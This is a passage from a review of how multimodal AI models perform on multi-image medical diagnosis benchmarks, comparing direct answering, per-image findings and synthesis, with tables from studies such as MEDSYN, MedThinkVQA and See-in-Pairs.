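| Joint reasoning | Name the disease from several images | 63.4% | 68.0% | 57.3% |
| Comparative analysis | Find which of four images matches a sample | 54.4% | 52.8% | 57.7% |
| Comprehensive perception | Judge change over time | 66.2% | 44.9% | 67.0% |
| In-context learning | Answer closed questions after worked examples | 47.8% | 66.8% | 45.8% |

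Some of the tasks are further from radiology than their names suggest. For "spatial ordering", Xu and colleagues cut one picture into four blocks and asked models for the right arrangement. Gemini 3 Pro scored 81.7% and GPT-5.1 scored 37.3%, but the task does not test whether a model can follow a blood vessel through a stack of CT slices. Several other tasks mix images of different people, for example by asking how many of the pictures show a given eye disease.

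Xu and colleagues conclude that open models lose accuracy as the number of images grows, while closed models cope. Their figures by number of images support this only in part:

| Model | 2 images | 3 images | 4 images | 6 images | 10 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (closed) | 68.2% | 56.0% | 69.2% | 61.9% | 69.7% |
| Doubao-Seed 1.6 (closed) | 62.4% | 47.5% | 64.4% | 49.8% | 58.7% |
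| Qwen-VL-Plus (closed) | 61.0% | 50.7% | 65.5% | 52.9% | 56.8% |
| GPT-5.1 (closed) | 64.3% | 49.8% | 65.1% | 47.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (open) | 55.6% | 45.6% | 54.8% | 23.8% | 29.6% |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B (open) | 51.3% | 47.2% | 61.3% | 19.3% | 29.6% |
| Lingshu-7B (open) | 49.0% | 32.7% | 47.7% | 21.5% | 25.1% |
| Fleming-VL-8B (open) | 52.3% | 53.9% | 44.2% | 43.1% | 25.6% |

GPT-5.1, a closed model, lost 29 points going from two images to ten. The open models in this comparison are also small, at 7 or 8 billion parameters, so their size may matter more than their being open.

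The table's columns differ in more than the number of images. Seven of the eight models did worse with three images than with two and then recovered with four, which would not happen if extra images simply overloaded them. More likely, the three-image questions come from harder tasks than the four-image questions. Samples with worked examples average 6.3 images, against 3.2 to 4.0 in the other groups, so the right-hand columns probably contain many of them. To separate the effect of more images from the effect of harder questions, researchers have to add images to the same case, as Yao and colleagues did with MedThinkVQA.

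### From a list of diagnoses to one

Doctors facing a difficult case first list the diagnoses that could explain it, then use the evidence to choose one. *MEDSYN* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on each step separately, using 452 published cases, 398 in English and 54 in Chinese. The average case has 8.4 images from about four kinds of evidence. These kinds include CT, MRI, laboratory results, microscope slides and electrical recordings, so the test goes well beyond radiology.

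In the listing step, each model wrote a ranked list of diagnoses, and GPT-5 judged whether it included the correct one or a close synonym. In the choosing step, the model picked one answer from several options. Chen and colleagues took the wrong options from a list GPT-5 had written for the same case, keeping those that closely resembled the correct diagnosis. Clinicians then checked that the evidence ruled out each wrong option. Two senior physicians did both steps on the English cases. Chen and colleagues also repeated the choosing step for some models, replacing the images with experts' written findings.

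| English cases | Correct diagnosis on the list | Correct choice, from images | Correct choice, from expert-written findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior physicians (average of 2) | 77.1% | 72.1% | not tested |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.6% | 60.5% | 75.1% |
| o3 | 86.2% | 64.1% | 75.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.9% | 64.6% | not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.6% | 62.8% | not tested |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 73.6% | 49.9% | 65.6% |
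| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 60.7% | 38.7% | 52.3% |

The best models listed the right diagnosis more often than the physicians did, but chose it less often. The physicians' accuracy fell 5 points between listing and choosing, and the 18 models' accuracy fell about 20 points on average.

The models' lead in listing possible diagnoses is less certain than their deficit in choosing one. A list counts as correct if the diagnosis appears anywhere on it, so long lists have an advantage. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-5, which judged the lists, may favour wording like its own, and the two models with the highest listing scores are both from OpenAI. The cases had also appeared in medical journals, so they may have been in some models' training data. *MedReaMM (2026)* tested 23 models on 625 cases from leading clinical journals, and most of them ranked the right diagnosis in their top ten in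 fewer than half of the cases. In MEDSYN's English cases, 17 of the 18 models listed the right diagnosis more than half of the time. Listing scores therefore depend a good deal on the cases and the judge.

The lower choosing scores might come from poor reasoning or from poor reading of the images. The last column of the table suggests it is mostly poor reading. With expert-written findings, GPT-5.2 gained almost 15 points, about half the gap between its listing and choosing scores, and scored higher than the physicians, who had worked from images. But the experts' text may also have made the task easier, because a written finding can already contain some of the interpretation that leads to the diagnosis.

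Chen and colleagues also tested whether models rely too much on the patient's history. When they removed the history and examination findings, Lingshu's accuracy at choosing from a list of diagnoses rose from 36.9% to 44.0%, HuatuoGPT-Vision's from 38.7% to 42.2%, and that of their base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, by half a point. But in the Aachen study, a few facts about the patient more than doubled average accuracy. The results probably differ because the tasks did. A history helps a model that has to think of a diagnosis unaided, but the options in MEDSYN were all similar diseases, and the history probably fitted most of them. The test covered only these three small models, so the result may not hold for larger ones.

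To measure how much weight a model gives to one kind of evidence, Chen and colleagues compared its answer probabilities with and without that evidence:

$$S^{(m)} = \mathrm{JSD}\big(p(y \mid \mathcal{E}) \,\|\, p(y \mid \mathcal{E} \setminus \{e_m\})\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ is all the evidence in a case, $e_m$ is one kind of it, such as the CT images, and *p*(*y*) is the probability of each answer *y*. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. The researchers computed *S* once with the evidence as images and once with it as expert-written findings. The two values would be similar if a model read the images as well as the experts did, but they rarely were. For microscope slides, removing the images usually changed the answer less than removing the text. Instructing the three small models to pay attention to the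 slides raised accuracy by 0.3 to 1.5 percentage points, or one to six of 398 cases.

### The same patient over time

Comparing scans from two dates is harder than reading each one well. Suppose a model detects 90% of pneumonias and correctly clears 90% of X-rays without one, and that its errors on the two X-rays are independent. If a patient has pneumonia on both dates or on neither, the model will give different answers for the two X-rays 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), wrongly suggesting that the patient has improved or worsened.

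Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer 208 multiple-choice questions about differences between two visits. Some questions involved judging how disease had progressed between two chest X-rays, and others used follow-up scans of brain tumours. GPT-4o scored 29.8%, below all five open models tested without extra training, though its score has a margin of error of 6 points. Two models that the team had trained on similar questions scored 50.0% and 52.9%.

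MedMultiBench takes its 702 questions on change over time from the same source. The best model, GLM-4.5V, scored 71.1%, while GPT-5.1 scored 66.2% and the older GPT-4o scored 53.6%. Gemini 3 Pro, which led on most other tasks, scored only 44.9%. The published examples have two or three options, such as "stable" and "advancing", so guessing would score between a third and a half. By that measure, Gemini 3 Pro did hardly better than chance, and GLM-4.5V's score is modest.

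A model can also choose the right answer after comparing the scans incorrectly. In one published example, Doubao-Seed 1.6 wrote that a brain tumour looked less prominent or smaller on the later scan, but then correctly chose "stable". A doctor who read the explanation might have concluded that the treatment was working.

Zhang and colleagues trained a specialised model, MedReCo-VLM, to describe changes between scans directly. They collected more than 690,000 images with radiologists' reports and had a text model split each report into statements about particular body parts, findings and diseases. For a pair of scans, the text model turned the two statements about the same item into a question with four options, for example whether a cloudy area in the lung had cleared. To limit questions that could be answered from the text alone, they trained a text-only model on half of the questions, ran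 it on the other half, and removed those it answered correctly at least three times out of four.

On pairs of scans from the same patient, MedReCo-VLM beat existing specialised models by 14.5 to 46.5 percentage points on chest X-rays and by 13.0 to 27.9 points on CT, depending on the finding. In one CT pair, the comparison model reported that cloudy areas in the lungs had spread when they had cleared. In another, it called new cloudy areas stable. Some of the gain may come from familiarity, because Zhang and colleagues wrote the training and test questions by the same process. However, MedReCo-VLM also scored 87.1% on two sets of paired chest X-ray questions that other researchers wrote.

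On CT, the gain for lesion size was only 2.0 points. This is a serious weakness because decisions about lung nodules and tumours often depend on a few millimetres of growth. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding separate tools that outline and measure the lesion. They did not test GPT, Gemini or Claude, so their results do not show how far the strongest general-purpose models trail a model trained to compare images.

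### Comparing a patient with a reference image

Healthy scans are plentiful, and trainees learn by looking at normal and abnormal images together. Jin, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *See-in-Pairs*, tested whether models also benefit. They gave five small open models a patient's image, with or without a healthy person's image beside it, and asked for a diagnosis. Their chest X-ray tasks were pneumonia and oedema (fluid in the lungs), with equal numbers of X-rays with and without the disease. These are the results without any extra training:

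| Model | Pneumonia, balanced accuracy: alone / with reference | Oedema, balanced accuracy: alone / with reference |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 55.3% / 58.4% | 50.1% / 52.8% |
| Phi-3.5 | 51.7% / 54.7% | 49.9% / 50.7% |
| NVILA-8B | 69.3% / 61.8% | 76.7% / 73.5% |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision | 60.2% / 54.4% | 56.9% / 58.8% |
| LLaVA-Med | 50.3% / 50.0% | 50.2% / 50.1% |

The two general-purpose models, Qwen and Phi, gained up to 3 points but stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing. NVILA, the best at reading chest X-rays, did worse on both tasks when given a reference.

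Jin and colleagues also report F1 scores, which improved far more. Phi's F1 for oedema rose from 0.06 to 0.63, while its balanced accuracy barely changed. Answering "yes" every time would have given an F1 of 0.67, so the reference image mostly made Phi answer "yes" more often.

Extra training on pairs of images gave steadier results. Jin and colleagues trained Qwen, Phi and NVILA with references and compared them with versions trained on single images. On the two chest tasks, the paired versions ranged from 0.9 points worse to 3.3 points better than the best single-image version. Gains on skin and eye images were often larger. Qwen, for example, rose from 66.9% to 79.4% on a task with three kinds of skin lesion.

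The choice of reference hardly mattered. Jin and colleagues picked healthy images at random, by sex, by view, by similarity or from another hospital. Balanced accuracy for pneumonia stayed between 68.4% and 69.1%, and the model's answers agreed with those from random references at least 95% of the time. They take this as a sign that the method is robust, but the same result would appear if the trained model made little use of the reference. In that case, the benefit would come from the extra variety during training rather than from comparison at the time of reading.

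A doctor may instead want to compare a puzzling finding with scans of known diseases. Zhang and colleagues built a search tool, MedReCo, for this purpose. The user names a feature, and MedReCo ranks stored scans by how closely they match the patient's scan in that feature. On six groups of easily confused findings, its top result was a match more often than that of the best existing tools, by an average of 8.6 percentage points. The largest gain, 17.2 points, was for telling a swollen, blocked kidney from harmless cysts in the same place. Zhang and colleagues defined a match by how similar the radiologists' reports were, so a feature that a report left out could not count. They did not test whether the retrieved scans led to better diagnoses.

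Worked examples are another kind of reference, and their effect depends on the task. Xu and colleagues found that almost every model wrote better reports after seeing one example report, probably because it showed the expected style. On counting and ordering questions, one example often left accuracy unchanged or lowered it. But GPT-6 Astra did better on the alignment test after seeing two example pairs.

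Comparing whole groups of patients is a different problem from comparing one patient's scans. *RadDiff* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that describes what is more common in one large group of chest X-rays than in another. One model captions 20 X-rays from each group, and a language model proposes differences from the captions. Another model then scores every X-ray for how well it fits each proposed difference, and the system ranks the differences by the gap between the two groups' average scores.

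On 57 pairs of groups with known differences, the general-purpose version of this method ranked the right difference first for one pair (1.75%). Replacing its captioning and scoring models with ones trained on chest X-rays raised that to 28.9%. Adding better prompts, direct access to the images, repeated rounds and zooming in brought the full system, RadDiff, to 47.4%, but it scored only 23.1% on the 13 hardest pairs. The general-purpose version used older and weaker components than today's leading models, so its score doesn't show how well those models would do.

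When Shen and colleagues used RadDiff to compare X-rays of pneumonia patients who died with those of patients who survived, it found more tubes and catheters, as well as more extensive lung disease, in those who died. The tubes are a real difference between the X-rays, but they reflect how ill the doctors already thought the patients were. Any kind of comparison can pick up differences like this.

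## Reporting each image separately and then combining the reports

A person with six images of one patient can upload them together and ask for a diagnosis, or take the model through the case in steps. In the stepwise approach, the model first writes per-image findings, which are short statements of what each image shows. In the synthesis, it combines these statements into one summary, and then it names a diagnosis. A radiologist's report has a similar order, with the findings before the impression. With the separate statements, a doctor can check each one against its image.

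Let *Z*₁ to *Z*ₙ be the visual tokens of the *n* images and **x** the question with the patient's history. A model that answers directly draws its answer *A* from $P(A \mid \mathbf{x}, Z_1, \dots, Z_n)$. A model that works in steps does this instead:

$$C_i \sim P(C \mid Z_i), \qquad S \sim P(S \mid C_1, \dots, C_n), \qquad A \sim P(A \mid \mathbf{x}, S)$$

Here *C*ᵢ is the text about image *i* and *S* is the summary. In this strict version, the model no longer has the images when it writes the summary or the answer, so its only information about the scan is the text it has already written. A looser version supplies the images again at each step.

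The case for the method rests on four premises:

1. A model reads an image better alone than among several.
2. The written findings keep what matters for the diagnosis.
3. Models reason well from text.
4. An error in one image's findings does not spoil the whole.

The evidence supports the premise about reasoning from text fairly well. It is thin, mixed or unfavourable for the others.

### A benchmark with the steps built in

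Yao and colleagues designed MedThinkVQA around these steps. It has 8,067 teaching cases from Eurorad, 7,347 for training and 720 for testing. Cases average 6.62 images overall and 8.12 in the test set. About three-quarters of the test cases include at least two kinds of image, such as CT and MRI, and 30% include follow-up scans. Eurorad supplies a radiologist's caption for every image and a summary of all the imaging, so the researchers could either give a model the experts' intermediate text or have it write its own.

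When a case's radiologist listed more diagnoses than would fit in the five answer options, Yao and colleagues favored the wrong ones that OpenAI's o4-mini had chosen. This makes the test harder than picking wrong answers at random would.

| Reader | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Two clinicians (on 96 of the cases) | 77.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.2, maximum reasoning | 54.9% |
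| Qwen3.5-397B | 52.2% |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 49.6% |
| Lingshu-32B | 43.2% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning | 39.7% |
| MedGemma 27B | 31.8% |

With 720 cases, the margin of error is about 3.6 points, so the order of the top three models is uncertain. The clinicians' margin is about 8 points, which still leaves them clearly ahead. One clinician was a radiologist and the other a surgeon, so two radiologists might have done better. The comparison includes no models from autumn 2026.

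### Whether a model reads an image better alone

Yao and colleagues hid some of each case's images and then revealed more in stages.

| Share of images shown | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, thinking | 38.8% | 38.1% | 43.5% | 45.7% | 48.6% | 50.6% |
| Lingshu-32B | 32.1% | 36.3% | 40.7% | 42.5% | 41.9% | 43.2% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 24.0% | 31.8% | 35.7% | 37.1% | 41.4% | 40.7% |
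| GPT-5 mini, medium reasoning | 28.5% | 35.3% | 35.4% | 36.7% | 38.6% | 39.6% |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 23.2% | 26.1% | 25.7% | 26.0% | 26.0% | 29.6% |

At medium reasoning effort, GPT-5 scored 32.6% with no images and 47.4% with four-fifths of them. In Yao and colleagues' own results, Qwen3.5-27B scored 38.8% without images and GPT-5.2 scored 36.5%, while blind guessing would score 20%. These results don't support their claim that the task is close to a blind guess without images. GPT-5.2 scored 52.9% with all the images at the same reasoning effort, so much of its score came from the text despite the filtering.

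Accuracy rose overall as images were added, and no step in the table lowered it by more than a point. The models could still have read each image less well, because the information in the new images could have outweighed any confusion they caused. The two clinicians judged that 88% of the images in their 96 cases supported the diagnosis, so there was plenty of information to gain.

A direct test would be to ask a model about the same finding in the same image twice, once alone and once among other images. The closest published results conflict. GPT-4o did about as well on questions about one image in a group as on questions about an image shown alone. But most chest X-ray report generators got worse on at least one metric when given extra images from the same examination (Seibold, Jaus and colleagues, 2026, *Radiological Report Generation as Grounded Set Prediction*).

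Two of GPT-5's mistakes on MedThinkVQA show what separate reading could gain and lose. A 26-year-old woman had nine CT slices showing three separate places where arteries squeezed a neighbouring structure: the bowel, the vein from the left kidney and a vein in the pelvis. GPT-5 diagnosed the squeezed bowel and mentioned only that other compressions "may be present". A separate report on each slice would probably have put the two veins into words. (The patient did have the syndrome GPT-5 named, so its answer was incomplete rather than false.)

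The other patient was a nine-year-old boy with an unusual form of tuberculosis, whose scans covered almost eleven months. GPT-5 chose *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, which fits the middle of the series, when his lungs were full of cysts. An important clue was his slow, nearly complete recovery afterward, which no single image could show. Separate reports would preserve that clue only if each was dated and described the cysts in comparable terms.

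### How much of the image survives in words

In *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts*, Wu and colleagues divide chain of thought into stages. The model first takes in the visual tokens *Z* and the question **x**. It then describes what it sees in *k* tokens, *C* = *c*₁ … *c*ₖ:

$$P(C \mid \mathbf{x}, Z) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} P(c_i \mid \mathbf{x}, Z, c_{<i})$$

Finally it reasons from that description to an answer, in the remaining tokens *R* = *c*ₖ₊₁ … *c*_L:

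$$P(R \mid \mathbf{x}, Z, C) = \prod_{j=k+1}^{L} P(c_j \mid \mathbf{x}, Z, C, c_{k+1:j-1})$$

The image *Z* appears in both formulas, so the model could still consult it while reasoning. But Wu and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that as the text grows, a model attends less to the image and more to its own words. Separate per-image reports can make this worse, because the strict version of that method omits *Z* from the second formula.

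Their main evidence is the comparison on five medical question sets, where chain of thought lowered every model's average accuracy:

| Model | Direct answer | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Hulu-Med-7B (specialised) | 76.4% | 62.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.1% | 67.0% |
| Lingshu-7B (specialised) | 70.4% | 61.9% |
| InternVL3-8B | 63.2% | 58.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.4% | 59.1% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 58.4% | 57.0% |
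| GPT-4o mini | 50.5% | 46.2% |

Qwen3-VL did better with chain of thought on five sets of non-medical questions, so writing out the steps isn't harmful in general. Part of the gap on medical questions may come from the answer format. The direct prompt asked for "a single word or phrase", and the two specialised models, which probably trained on many such short answers, lost the most with chain of thought.

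Chain of thought also lost more accuracy than direct answering when Wu and colleagues removed the image or replaced it with a black one, as it did when they blurred it. An answer that stays right without an image must have come from the text, so direct answering's smaller losses don't show that the model reads images better that way. Chain of thought seems to depend more on the image, so it loses more accuracy when the model reads the image badly.

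On a dataset called SLAKE, they also gave the models the coordinates of a box around the relevant region, a description written by what they call an expert-level model, or both.

| Model | Method | No help | Description | Description and box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Direct | 71.9% | 82.0% | 84.4% |
| | Chain of thought | 66.2% | 81.2% | 84.5% |
| InternVL3-8B | Direct | 74.0% | 82.0% | 85.1% |
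| | Chain of thought | 68.7% | 80.0% | 85.3% |
| Lingshu-7B | Direct | 82.0% | 82.4% | 85.6% |
| | Chain of thought | 75.8% | 78.5% | 85.8% |
| Hulu-Med-7B | Direct | 87.4% | 87.6% | 88.5% |
| | Chain of thought | 63.2% | 71.8% | 77.9% |

With both kinds of help, three of the four models did as well with chain of thought as without it. The description helped most when the model read the image poorly on its own, and it barely changed the direct answers of the two specialised models. Wrong boxes and descriptions severely lowered accuracy with chain of thought. So a written description helps when its writer reads the image better than the model using it, and a model that writes its own description doesn't have that advantage.

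Asking the model to draw its own box first carries the same risk. *See, Think, Use* (2026), a protocol for diagnosing errors on general images, found that locating objects first corrects a model's answers about pictures that contradict common expectations, if the boxes are right. On medical images, GPT-5.5's boxes around the smallest targets hardly overlapped the correct ones.

### Models reading their own findings

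Yao and colleagues tested this directly on 200 random cases from the 720 in MedThinkVQA. They gave four models the images along with an image hint (the captions), a summary of all the imaging, or both. In one version the Eurorad experts had written this text, and in the other the tested model wrote it before answering. The accuracies below follow from the gains and ratios the paper reports.

| Model | Without extra text | With expert summary | Change with expert summary | Change with its own text |
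|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.5% | 87.5% | +42.0 points | −7.0 to −9.5 points |
| GPT-5 mini | 43.5% | 85.0% | +41.5 points | −6.5 to −12.0 points |
| GPT-5 nano | 31.5% | 82.0% | +50.5 points | −3.0 to −6.0 points |
| MedGemma 27B | 35.0% | 76.5% | +41.5 points | −3.5 to −12.5 points |

In the paper's results, every model did worse with every kind of text it had written itself, although the introduction says that such text "yields only small gains or even hurts performance".

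The sample is only 200 cases, though. GPT-5 got 14 to 19 fewer right. A net loss of 14 would be hard to attribute to chance if 40 of its answers had switched between right and wrong, but chance could explain it if 80 had. GPT-5 nano's smallest loss was six cases. All four models did worse in every setting, so the direction of the effect is fairly secure, even though they were tested on the same cases.

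It is less clear why a model does worse with its own notes when it still has the images. Yao and colleagues suggest that the notes omit or misstate details such as the side and exact location, that the extra text draws attention away from the images, and that models trust text too much. Their evidence is that the models' descriptions share few word sequences with the experts' (ROUGE-L of about 0.13 to 0.16, where 1 is identical). This is weak because two correct descriptions can use different words and because GPT-5 scored barely higher than GPT-5 nano.

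Another possibility is that a model leaves a detail out of its description but still uses it when answering, as *VRIQ* (2026), a benchmark of visual puzzles, warns. If so, a model that relies on its description loses information it would have used in a direct answer.

Longer reasoning did help some models on the same benchmark. GPT-5.2 gained 5 points from maximum reasoning and Qwen3.5-397B gained 6.5, while several smaller Qwen models lost accuracy. It is odd that reasoning helped the GPT-5 models while their own findings hurt them, since the model writes both. The reason may be that a model can take back a guess while reasoning, whereas findings that come back as part of the question look like established facts. Nobody seems to have tested this.

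### Reasoning from someone else's findings

The gains from expert summaries suggest that models reason well once they have good text, as does older research. Schramm, Preis and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Multimodal Prompt Elements on Diagnostic Performance of GPT-4(V)*, gave the image-reading version of GPT-4 30 difficult brain MRI cases. They varied the input and counted an answer as correct if the correct diagnosis was among the model's first three suggestions.

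| Input | Correct |
|---|---|
| Images | 4.4% |
| Images with arrows on the key findings | 2.2% |
| Images and history | 21.1% |
| Written description | 56.7% |
| Images and written description | 60.0% |
| History and written description | 61.1% |
| Everything | 67.8% |

GPT-4 got three more answers right out of 90 (30 cases, three attempts each) when it was given the images as well as the description, so it was working almost entirely from the text. In the journal version of the study, which Health Imaging's *Prompts matter* covers, GPT-4 scored 69% when given everything.

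These figures are probably too high. Two neuroradiology residents who knew the diagnoses wrote the descriptions. They avoided the most specific terms, but they still knew which details to mention. The researchers used the model through Perplexity, a search engine, and 20 of the 30 cases had already been published, so the model might have found some of them online. Schramm and colleagues pointed out that nobody had yet tried descriptions written by a model, which MedThinkVQA later did.

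The expert summaries in MedThinkVQA have a similar flaw. In one case, the correct diagnosis is a tear where the kidney joins the ureter, the tube that carries urine to the bladder. The expert summary reports urine leaking from a breach at that junction and mentions the treatment, a stent in the ureter, which leaves the model little to work out. GPT-5's 42-point gain therefore comes both from a better reading of the images and from being given much of the diagnosis.

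*LLM Support in Brain MRI Shows an Expertise Paradox* (2026) avoids this problem. Schramm, Le Guellec and colleagues had neuroradiologists, radiology residents, and neurology or neurosurgery residents describe 40 brain MRI scans from the images and a short history. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 then suggested diagnoses from these descriptions. All three models did best with the neuroradiologists' text and worst with the neurology and neurosurgery residents' text, which was also the least correct and complete. The models' medical knowledge stayed the same, so the difference came from the quality of the descriptions.

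Combining the findings also seems to help when an expert does it. In MedThinkVQA, accuracy was 8 to 15 points higher with the expert summary than with the expert captions, and adding the captions to the summary raised it by only another 0.5 to 5 points. The captions alone must still have raised accuracy by at least 26 points. The summary may have helped more partly because it is closer to the diagnosis.

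### When one wrong report spoils the case

If a model reads each image correctly 85% of the time, and its errors on different images are independent, the chance that it reads all *n* images correctly is 0.85ⁿ. For six images, that is about 38%, so at least one of the six reports is wrong about 62% of the time. How much an error affects the combined report depends on what that image contributes.

| What the images show | What the model needs | Chance of success |
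|---|---|---|
| Six different things, all necessary for the diagnosis | All six reports right | 38% |
| Three necessary things, and three images that add nothing | Those three reports right | 61% |
| The same abnormality in all six | At least four reports right | 95% |
| Nothing abnormal, but any abnormal report counts | No false alarm in six | 38% |

When the images show much the same thing, as neighbouring CT slices often do, a synthesis that follows the majority of the reports would be right far more often than any single report. When each image shows something different, there is no majority to follow. One MedThinkVQA patient had parasitic cysts in the brain, lungs and liver, and the pattern across the three organs pointed to the diagnosis. GPT-5 chose a brain abscess and did not mention the liver. Reporting each image separately would have required it to describe the liver, but if it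 had misread that image, it could still have missed the pattern.

Assuming that errors are independent overestimates how often the majority is right and underestimates how often every report is right. A model with a fixed blind spot makes the same mistake on every image. If its errors always occurred together, all six reports would be right in 85% of cases, but a majority would also be right in only 85%, and unanimous agreement would not make the reports more likely to be correct. In practice, errors fall somewhere between these two extremes, and where they fall varies by finding. Qwen2.5-VL missed all 432 pneumothoraces in one test, so six separate reports from it on a patient with a pneumothorax would almost certainly agree that there was none.

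The last row of the table matters most for ordinary patients. Keeping every abnormality from every report would catch more disease, but with these numbers it would also give 62% of healthy patients at least one false finding. Seibold and colleagues had this problem with chest X-rays. Simply pooling the findings from several views lowered the F1 score. Only a small network trained to merge the findings, by learning which ones match across views and which to drop, did better than a single image.

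MedThinkVQA's error audit shows how often such mistakes occur and whether they change the answer. Yao and colleagues split the models' explanations into single steps. Two medical experts checked 202 steps from 50 cases and found errors in 44 of them (22%). They classed 34 of the 44 as misread or missed image evidence and the other 10 as faulty reasoning. The two experts agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.82. GPT-5 then judged all 6,425 steps of its own explanations on the full test:

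| | Cases GPT-5 answered correctly | Cases GPT-5 answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Steps that were factually right | 84.8% | 63.6% |
| Steps critical to the diagnosis that were right | 95.9% | 75.0% |

About 15% of the steps were wrong even when the final answer was right. The critical steps were much more accurate in those cases, which suggests that the answer depends on which steps are wrong. This is partly true by definition, since an error in a step the diagnosis depends on should usually make the diagnosis wrong.

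Of the 1,509 wrong steps, 64% involved misreading the images, 39% faulty reasoning and 24% wrong medical knowledge (a step could have several faults). GPT-5 judged its own steps, but its verdicts agreed well with the experts' on the steps the experts checked. Yao and colleagues also attribute most errors to reading the images and integrating evidence across them. Their audit can't separate these two causes because it has no category for failures to combine images.

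In one case from the audit, errors built on one another. A 39-year-old woman had nipple discharge, and her scans showed abscesses, or pockets of pus, in both breasts. GPT-5 began with the recorded history, which mentioned only one breast. It then wrongly reported a solid nodule inside a duct on the ultrasound and no inflammation on the MRI scan. From these findings it concluded that the pattern was typical of a papilloma, a benign growth in a duct. Five of its eight steps were wrong. The step from nodule to papilloma would have been sensible if the nodule had existed, so a doctor who read only the synthesis would have had no reason to doubt it.

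### Results in favour of describing first

Some studies have found that a separate description helps, mostly with weak models and single images. McLaughlin, Shubin and colleagues (2026), in *Is There Knowledge Left to Extract?*, tested four small open models: LLaVA and Gemma, and their medical versions, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma. They gave each model 100 images for each of four diagnoses, half of them with the disease. They first asked closed questions in six wordings. They then had each model describe the image freely, and GPT-5.1 judged from the description alone whether the disease was present.

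The F1 score for pneumonia on chest X-rays rose by about 10 points, to 65% for Gemma and 64% for MedGemma. For skin cancer, Gemma's score rose 23 points, also to 65%. MedGemma already detected brain tumours on MRI well, and its score barely changed (83% to 84%). On microscope images of breast cancer, results stayed near chance.

The improved scores for pneumonia and skin cancer are all still below the 67% that answering "yes" every time would earn. Much of Gemma's gain came from no longer refusing to answer. When asked directly whether pneumonia was present, Gemma declined on 84% of the X-rays, while GPT-5.1 always answered. MedGemma rarely refused when it had to answer in one word, and its accuracy on pneumonia hardly changed, from an average of 69.5% over the six direct wordings to 70% through descriptions.

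Byun, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time-Scaling for Zero-Shot Diagnosis with Visual-Language Reasoning*, had Llama 3.2, an 11-billion-parameter open model from Meta, describe each image 16 times with some randomness. The text part of the same model made a diagnosis from each description, and the researchers used the share of "disease" verdicts as the probability of disease:

$$P(\text{disease} \mid \text{image}) \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\text{verdict}_i = \text{disease}], \qquad N = 16$$

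They compared this with 16 direct answers and 16 chains of thought. The scores are AUCs.

| Images | Method | One sample | Sixteen samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colon tissue under the microscope | Direct answer | 0.557 | 0.562 |
| | Chain of thought | 0.475 | 0.529 |
| | Describe, then diagnose | 0.544 | 0.653 |
| Photographs of the retina | Direct answer | 0.607 | 0.707 |
| | Chain of thought | 0.580 | 0.672 |
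| | Describe, then diagnose | 0.570 | 0.705 |

One description did no better than one direct answer. Sixteen descriptions clearly beat 16 direct answers on the colon images and tied with them on the retinal images. Byun and colleagues also report a marked benefit from sampling on children's chest X-rays. So repetition accounts for much of the gain, and it also helps direct answering. Some of the rise also comes from the AUC itself, which tends to be higher when images are ranked more finely. A single yes/no verdict can sort images into only two groups, but the share of yes verdicts out of 16 can sort them into many more.

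Byun and colleagues also found that a neutral request to describe the visual features worked better than a request for features linked to a particular disease, which led the model to find that disease too often. This is a practical reason to have the model write the findings before asking it for a diagnosis. However, a neutral description may leave out the detail that decides the case, and they suggest this is one reason one description alone did poorly. All their images were 224 pixels square, too small to show many radiological signs.

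The evidence for separating findings from prose is clearer for specialised systems. Seibold and colleagues trained a network to list the findings on a chest X-ray, each with a name, location and severity, and a small language model to write the report from that list. They compared this with a system of the same size, with the same kind of image encoder, that wrote the report straight from the image. On one collection, the system that used the list scored an F1 of 0.606 for findings, and the other scored 0.540. On a second collection, from elsewhere, the scores were closer, at 0.549 and 0.528.

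*Decoupling Perception from Generation for Agentic 3D CT Report Generation* (2026) describes a similar division for CT. A controlling program chooses which set questions to ask about the scan, a specialised model answers them, and a language model edits the answers into a report. In both systems, a network trained for the purpose first produces labels rather than free prose. Neither result shows that a general-purpose model would benefit from writing its own findings.

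### Versions without a published test

Yao and colleagues had one model write about a case and then read its own text together with the images. No published study appears to have tried the strict version with a leading model, in which each image gets a separate request and a final request contains only the resulting text. This version could do better if the main problem is having many images in one request, or worse if the loss comes from turning images into words. GPT-5 is the strongest model in the experiment on self-generated text, and newer models read images better, so the size of the loss may have changed.

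Another gap in the research is human correction between the steps, where a radiologist could check and fix each per-image statement before the model combines them. The gains from expert text give a rough upper limit on the benefit, but the experts who wrote that text knew the diagnosis, and a radiologist correcting a draft would not. Correction would also take time, and a tired radiologist might accept an error because the draft seems plausible. It is also unclear whether asking for fixed details about every image, such as side, position, size and date, would preserve enough information for the combined report.

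A fair test would give every method the same cases and a similar amount of computing, because extra reasoning and repeated sampling both improve direct answers. It would also need more than 200 cases. If one method is right and the other wrong on a fifth of the cases, the margin of error on the difference in their accuracy is about 6 percentage points with 200 cases and about 3 with 720.

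## Types of error and how often they occur

A model can reach a wrong diagnosis by missing a finding, inventing one, or describing one correctly but misinterpreting it. Missed findings are harder for a doctor to catch than invented ones, which the doctor can check by looking at the spot the model names.

### The RadLE classification

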